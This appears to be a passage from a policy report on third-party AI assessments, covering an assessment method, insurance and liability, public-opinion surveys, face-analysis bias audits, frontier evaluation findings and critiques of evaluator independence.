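The assessor starts by finding the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users, and members of the communities the system affects. One person may fill several roles. The assessor interviews them about the stages they took part in and collects evidence such as data, code, models and documents. The assessor then scores the system with a maturity matrix, a table that describes poor, basic, good and excellent practice at each stage. The matrix has separate rows for the process people followed and for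 the outcome. For example, when the assessor scores whether a system suits the organisation, the team gets the lowest process score if it never considered how people do the task today, and the system gets the lowest outcome score if the status quo is better in every relevant way.

The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor didn't get enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of what the industry expects as a minimum.
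3. The system meets the minimum, but there isn't evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and the most advanced industry standards.

The first grade is a good idea, because a company that withholds evidence can't present the missing findings as a clean report. The grades are less useful for an investment decision, because the researchers meant every topic in the matrix to carry equal weight. Value for money is one topic among many, so a board that cared about it would have to read the relevant rows as well as the grade.

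They tried the method on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, much like the one the logistics company is considering. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on it, for an hour or two each, and found that the project had gone wrong at the start. A leader told them the project came from the firm's eagerness to show that it was "doing something in the AI domain". The firm had little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and the tool's designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". Users responded badly to the tool in testing, and the firm abandoned it.

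The other system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people, three of whom were future users. One of these users wanted to know how the model would eventually affect people, but had found no way to get concrete information about it. The project had been through three teams, so some knowledge about early decisions had left with the people who made them.

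Both cases support the researchers' advice to assess a project early, when it is cheaper to change and people still remember why they made their decisions. If a company can afford only one assessment, they think the best time may be the value proposition stage. A few conversations with future users would probably have raised doubts about the tagging tool before anybody built it. Most of the certificates and audits on sale come much later, after the company has spent the money.

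The evidence for the method is thin. The researchers built the matrix partly from the tagging interviews, so it was likely to suit that case. They also knew the tagging tool had failed before they looked for the causes, and hindsight makes causes easier to find. They collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so they hardly tested the half of the method that concerns outcomes. They interviewed no users of the tagging tool and nobody in need of housing. A user of the housing system warned that people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all.

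The researchers also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, recruited through their own contacts and referrals. After a ten-minute presentation, and without having used the method, most thought it was sound and expected it to be usable. One found it too high-level, and another thought it worked less well for general-purpose AI. A third, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to an outside assessment of this kind. The accounting firm PwC, which could sell such assessments, sponsors the centre that helped to fund the study. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and want longer studies that compare teams using the method with teams that don't. Such studies could also record whether the method's early warnings saved money.

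### Who bears the loss

Suppose the logistics company buys the tool, and the tool labels a shipment of hazardous chemicals as harmless. There is a fire, and a customer claims $2 million. Software contracts often limit what a vendor has to pay, and here the limit is one year's fees, or $300,000. The logistics company has to pay the other $1.7 million unless its insurer does. A good assessment of the tool might help the company show in court that it had been careful, but it doesn't shift any of the loss to anyone else.

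Whether the insurer pays depends on the policy's wording. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the two sides are left to argue over whether an AI's mistake counts as an ordinary business error. The company has to pay if the policy has an AI exclusion, a clause that removes losses caused by AI from the cover. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, governments had yet to settle insurers' requests about such exclusions, and urged governments to decide quickly "one way or the other". With either decision, the logistics company would know whether it could rely on its existing policy or needed separate cover. Brundage and colleagues also want governments that buy from frontier AI companies to require explicit cover for AI risks, whether in a special policy or a general one.

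Insurers have reason to worry about AI beyond its novelty, because a fault in one model could affect many clients at once. If an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $500,000, and the failures are unrelated, it can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $50 million, and can set its premiums accordingly. But if all the clients use the same model, and there is a 1% chance a year that one fault affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in a bad one. The average is still $50 million a year, but a bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

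Assessing each client's policies and training would do little about a shared fault like that. An audit of the model's developer could do more, so the frontier audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would be of some use to an insurer, even though they don't assess value for money.

An insurer has a reason to offer certified clients better terms only if they make fewer or smaller claims. Suppose that 2% of uncertified clients and 1% of certified ones make a claim each year, and that the average claim is $500,000. A certified client then costs the insurer an average of $5,000 a year in claims instead of $10,000, so a discount of up to $5,000 would make sense. A company that paid $30,000 a year for its certificate would need some other benefit from it, such as sales to customers who insist on one.

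The insurer would also need enough claims to tell whether the difference was real, and collecting them could take years for a new kind of product. Until then, any discount for a certificate rests mostly on the insurer's judgment.

Unlike researchers who study certificates, the insurer doesn't need to know whether certification made anybody more careful. Even if the companies that apply were already careful, the insurer can still use the certificate to identify clients who will cost less, and charge them less. A company that wants to reduce its own risk needs to know whether getting certified would change anything. That is harder to establish, and an insurer's discount isn't evidence of it.

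The company behind AIUC-1 certifies and insures AI agents, so it could compare test results with insurance claims. Having to pay claims gives it a reason to test carefully, but it also earns money from certificates, and clients like easy tests. Outsiders could judge which incentive is stronger if the company published separate claim rates for agents that did well in its tests and agents that did badly.

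Ordinary liability insurance wouldn't help the logistics company with a tool that only loses money. At a 4% error rate, the tool costs the company $1,000 a month but harms nobody else, so nobody would make a claim. The company could instead ask the vendor to share the risk through a contract that refunds part of the fee for any month in which the error rate exceeds 3.75%. Since the two sides would have opposite interests in what counts as an error, they would do well to define it in advance and each pay half the fee of an independent assessor to count the errors.

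## Whether assessments deliver what the public expects

The logistics company can write its expectations into a contract and pay someone to check them, but a job applicant has no contract with the vendor of the ranking software or with its assessor, and rarely gets to say what the assessor should look for. Opinion surveys are the best evidence of what people in that position expect.

### What people say they want

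Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. (KPMG sells AI assurance.) They asked people whether they agreed with eight statements that began, "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if". KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the results:

| More willing to trust an AI system if… | Agreed |
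|---|---|
| people can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| somebody monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| organisations train their staff to use it safely | 84% |
| a human can correct, override or challenge it | 84% |
| laws, regulations or policies govern its use | 84% |
| it follows international AI standards | 83% |
| it is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
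| an independent third party has assured it | 74% |

Independent assurance ranked last in the survey. The phrase may have meant little to many respondents, or they may have doubted that the third party would be independent; the survey doesn't show which. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing, and the survey counted people whom a check would make only slightly more willing to trust a system the same as people it would win over completely. The answers show that few people object to checks, but not how much they value them.

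In November 2024, the research organisation NatCen surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,513 UK residents for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes. The survey asked which items on a list, if any, would make people more comfortable with AI. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 72% chose laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier, and 65% chose a way to appeal against an AI's decision. On a separate question, 88% said it was important for the government or regulators, and not just companies, to have the power to stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm.

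A smaller British poll in late 2025 mentioned the drawbacks of caution. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% of 1,928 adults wanted AI products held back "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". It also reports that 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and almost three-quarters wanted ethical or social limits on some uses of AI, including outright bans, even at a cost to the economy. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which commissioned the poll, and was arguing for stricter regulation. Few people would want to oppose products being "proved to be safe", but the question also said this could slow things down, and most respondents still agreed.

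Americans seem no more satisfied than the British with current laws and safeguards. In the Melbourne study, a third or less of the respondents in each country thought these were adequate, compared with 43% across all 47 countries.

EY's *How AI assessments can enhance confidence in AI* cites an EY survey of more than 15,000 people, in which 58% of consumers worried that organisations are failing to hold themselves accountable for negative uses of AI. EY sells assessments, and the article recommends them. Someone with that worry could still prefer a regulator, a court or a ban to an assessment.

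### Wanting a check and understanding it

In the Melbourne study, 83% of people did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic, where the EU's AI Act had entered into force a few months earlier, the figure was 95%. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of all respondents said they didn't feel they understood AI, or when and how people use it.

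About 43% of people think the current safeguards are adequate, but only 17% know of any, so at least a quarter consider the safeguards adequate without knowing of any. (The 43% combines answers to four questions, so this is approximate.) Belief that the rules are adequate correlated strongly with trust in AI, at 0.67. KPMG treats this as a reason to build an effective regulatory framework. That may be right, but people who already trust AI for other reasons may simply assume that someone is overseeing it.

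These questions show that people want checks, but not what they think a check proves. A researcher could test this by showing people a real document, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the vendor of the ranking software, and asking which statements follow from it: that the software is accurate, that it treats men and women equally, that it is legal, or that the vendor has a system for managing its AI. Only the last statement follows. If most people chose all four, a survey showing that certificates increase trust would be bad news, because the extra trust would be based on a misunderstanding.

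### What the assessments leave out

Some of what people ask for is close to what assessors do, and some of it is a job for somebody else.

| What people want | Support in the UK | What assessments offer |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release | 89% | For most stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU, the provider's own declaration; elsewhere, sometimes tests that put a limit on the failure rate |
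| Power to stop harmful products | 88% | A certifier can suspend a certificate, but the product can stay on sale |
| A way to appeal | 65% | A governance assessment can check that a complaints channel exists |
| An explanation with every decision | 62% | Assessors more often measure accuracy or differences between groups |
| Limits on some uses, even profitable ones | Almost 75% | Assessors usually take the use as given |

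Only 8% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey thought accuracy was more important than explanations. An assessor's finding that the ranking software is right 90% of the time matters a great deal to the employer, but a rejected applicant may care more about why the software rejected them.

Four kinds of harm or complaint tend to fall outside assessments altogether.

The first is harm to people who never chose to use the system. Bias audits cover job applicants, who are in this position, but nobody can list everyone who might see a fake video. In the British survey, 58% of people said they had come across deepfakes, and 94% were worried about the spread of harmful AI-generated content. An assessor could help by measuring how often a video generator refuses requests to imitate a real person, but the company paying for the assessment answers to its users and customers, and the person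 in the video may be neither.

Effects can also build up across many systems. Suppose the ranking software wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. If a good applicant applies to five employers that use five unrelated programs with this error rate, the chance that all five reject them is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about three in 10,000. If all five employers use the same program, and it judges the application the same way each time, the chance is one in five. An assessor would report a 20% error rate in both cases. Only a study of the whole market would show the difference, and no single vendor or employer has much reason to commission one. Likewise, 70% of people in the Melbourne study find it hard to trust information online because they can't tell what AI made, a problem for which no single product is responsible.

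Assessors usually arrive after someone has decided that a system should exist. Kim and colleagues' method does start with that decision, but from the point of view of an organisation deciding whether a project is worthwhile. Many people want somebody to be able to forbid a use of AI even if it works well and makes money. Legislators can do that, and assessors can then check whether companies comply.

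An assessment doesn't compensate anyone or reverse a decision. Assessors can examine how a company handles appeals and compensation, but a shallow check could mislead. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 250 people in a year, 20 of them appeal, and recruiters reinstate 15. An assessor who looked only at the appeals would see a working process that often finds in the applicant's favour, but 235 people would still have lost their chance of an interview. To detect this, the assessor would have to review a random sample of the rejections that weren't appealed.

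### Whether affected people take part

Half of the people in the British survey said that decisions about AI don't represent their views and values, while 27% said they do. The complaint has some basis, since civil society organisations had few of the seats on the committee that writes Europe's AI standards, and Kim and colleagues interviewed nobody in need of housing when they assessed a system for allocating housing assistance.

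It matters who decides what an assessment tests, because groups have different concerns. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* found that 39% of people overall were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. A committee that reflected the average opinion might give this risk one test among many. People who expect the police to stop them might want a much lower error rate, or might not want the police to use facial recognition at all.

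Amsterdam built software called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and put a lot of effort into making it fair. As MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw reported in 2025, the city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory group that includes people on benefits. The council objected to the whole project, not just its error rates. The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023, found that the software had developed new biases and was no better than the city's caseworkers, and abandoned it. The council had reached the right answer earlier and at less expense, but the city seems to have dropped the project because of the pilot's results rather than the council's objections.

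That is one case, and consultation may have worked better elsewhere, but it suggests that consultation achieves little unless someone has to act on it. The council could advise, but it couldn't stop the pilot. EU law gives consumer and worker organisations a similar position in standard-setting, where they can take part but not vote.

A policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute that studies the digital society, recommends mandatory outside audits under the AI Act, repeated periodically because systems and their surroundings change. It also recommends giving affected people a role in oversight and in writing standards, and accessible ways to seek redress. These measures would support each other. For instance, auditors could use complaints from applicants to decide which faults to look for the following year. But somebody would have to pay affected people for the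 time they spend on oversight and standards, or their places would go to people whose employers send them.

Assessors can also evaluate products on the public's behalf without waiting for a company to ask. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, publishes *AI Risk Assessments* of AI products used by children and in schools. It has published at least 22, scoring each product against the same eight principles, including whether the product is effective and whether it puts young people's safety above keeping them engaged. The assessments are written for parents, but parents didn't choose the principles, and hands-on testing can't reveal much about what happens inside the company that makes the product.

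### Whether publishing results changes anything

The best-known evidence that public findings can change companies' behaviour comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the study named the companies.

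Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 with two more companies, Amazon and Kairos, and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Error rate for all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
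| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions, which improved most on the group they had previously done worst on. But Amazon misclassified 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women, about the same error rate as IBM and Megvii had the year before.

Amazon and Kairos are a poor control group because nobody measured them in 2017, and they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't choose the three original companies at random, and five companies are a very small sample. The second test also used the same photographs as the first. A company that knew what kinds of faces were in the test could have focused on those, and its program might have improved less on other people. A program can also become very accurate at guessing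 sex from a photograph without anyone considering whether it should be used for that.

Even so, large improvements at all three named companies within about a year are unlikely to be a coincidence. The conditions were unusually favourable because every company faced the same test, journalists could report the result as a single number, and the companies could fix the problem without giving up a product or delaying a launch.

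Newer evidence on the most advanced models is much less encouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, reviews 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

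For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding. Governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on. A developer might fix a weakness quietly, perhaps because announcing it would help attackers, or might already have been working on it. By this standard, even Microsoft's improvement on darker-skinned women would have counted only if Microsoft had publicly linked it to the audit. The researchers' main complaint is that the public can't tell whether a developer has quietly fixed a weakness. They compare AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal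 arrangements for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes.

Companies' own tests may have no more influence than outside assessments. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a forum post from June 2025, argues that good evaluations are better than nothing but probably don't affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much. That was one person's judgment, and at least one company, OpenAI, has since paused training over a safety problem, though it did so after an incident rather than in response to an outside assessor's report.

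Readers of an assessment can't always act on it either. If an audit finds that hiring software is biased, an employer can buy different software, while an applicant can apply elsewhere only if there are other jobs and those employers use better software. Many applicants need work too much to be selective.

### Unearned credibility

An assessment may change what people think of a company without changing what the company does. In Terlaak and King's study of ISO 9000, certified plants seem to have gained customers, with little sign that their operations had improved. Critics of AI assessment worry that the same thing could happen on a larger scale.

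Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules make industry-captured evaluations look respectable. According to Bak-Coleman, the rules cover evaluators' current employment, for example, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. They also can't remove evaluators' fear of losing future access if they write a harsh report. Bak-Coleman argues that detailed rules make matters worse, because readers who see a long conflict-of-interest policy will assume that it covers the obvious cases.

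A loophole can exist without anyone having used it, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that evaluators with close ties to developers can still publish unwelcome findings. But readers usually see only the finished report, so they can't know what an evaluator with weaker ties to the developer would have written.

The usual reply is that partial checks are better than none. Brundage and colleagues take this view in proposing that audits start at the level of today's best practice. New York's bias audits had faults, but they gave researchers some figures to criticise.

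Whether a partial check reduces harm depends on how many dangerous products it catches and how much more people trust the products that pass. Suppose there are 100 AI products with 1,000 users each, and 20 of the products are dangerous. That exposes 20,000 people to a dangerous product. An assessor examines all 100 and certifies the 80 safe ones and 16 of the dangerous ones. The four that fail lose all their users. If certification makes people more confident and each certified product gains 500 users, the 16 remaining dangerous products will have 24,000 users in total. More people are then in danger than before, even though the assessment removed only dangerous products.

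If the assessor catches a share *c* of dangerous products, and certification multiplies the number of users by *u*, fewer people are exposed only when:

(1 − *c*) × *u* < 1

With *u* at 1.5, the assessor has to catch more than a third of the dangerous products, or at least seven of the 20. If certificates don't affect people's behaviour, catching even one helps. This calculation leaves out the benefit to the extra users of the 80 safe products, which could be large, and anything companies do to prepare for the assessment. But it does show that the critics need evidence that certificates make people less careful, and the defenders need evidence that assessors catch a good share of the serious faults. The Melbourne survey gives the critics a little support, since most people say assurance would make them more willing to trust AI and few know much about the rules behind it.

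Certificates limited to narrow claims would help both sides, because people would have less reason to relax about everything else.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) falls between the two camps. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, CDT says outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise than a company's own reviewers. It also says the work is hard because evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want, nobody can fully predict how people will use or misuse a system, and there is little agreement about which risks matter most. CDT therefore identifies eight factors that it considers necessary for outside assessment to work.

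In its guidance on those factors, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that assessors could overlook the most important ways harm comes about. With the ranking software, for example, the main problem might be how recruiters use the list. Finding out would require a broader assessment, and the vendor paying for it may have little interest in what recruiters do.

The American proposals in CDT's survey also differ on how to organise assessments. Some would have private organisations certify models against specific requirements. Others would put evaluators inside AI companies, or set up a government body to approve systems before release. Government approval comes closest to what 89% of respondents in the British poll wanted, though people who want AI "proved to be safe" might be less supportive if approval took two years.

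### Whose fault the gap is

Porter's three parts of the expectation gap help sort these complaints, although there are no figures for AI like those Porter collected for financial auditors.

Some expectations are unreasonable. If "proved to be safe" means that a product will never hurt anyone, no number of tests can establish it. It is also unreasonable to expect an assessor to ban a product or compensate its victims. But people can reasonably want a government or a court to do these things, so teaching them to expect less is not enough. A rejected applicant who is told that redress is outside the assessor's remit still needs somewhere to seek it.

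Deficient standards probably account for more of the gap. Assessors could check samples of rejected applications, report how many competing employers use the same program, or ask affected people which errors matter most, and some of this would be cheap. They mostly don't do it because no law or standard requires it and no client has asked. The AI Act's reliance on self-assessment is another deficiency in the standards, since a provider that signs its own declaration has done what the law requires. New York's lack of a minimum impact ratio is also one, at least for people who assume that a published audit means the software passed.

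Deficient performance is harder to estimate from outside because readers seldom see the work behind a conclusion, but there are some plausible examples. In its audit of X, BDO gave a positive conclusion on a duty that includes publishing error rates, but listed no step that checked for them. New York's enforcement department missed most of the potential problems that the Comptroller's staff found in the same bias audits, so weak work can probably go unnoticed even when someone is responsible for checking it.

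The Belfer Center's result doesn't fit any of the three parts of Porter's gap. An evaluator can have a reasonable task, follow a good standard and report a serious fault, and the company can still take no visible action. Porter was studying auditors, so the gap didn't include a client's failure to act on a good report. For members of the public who thought the system had been checked and would be safer for it, the result is much the same as if the assessment itself had fallen short.
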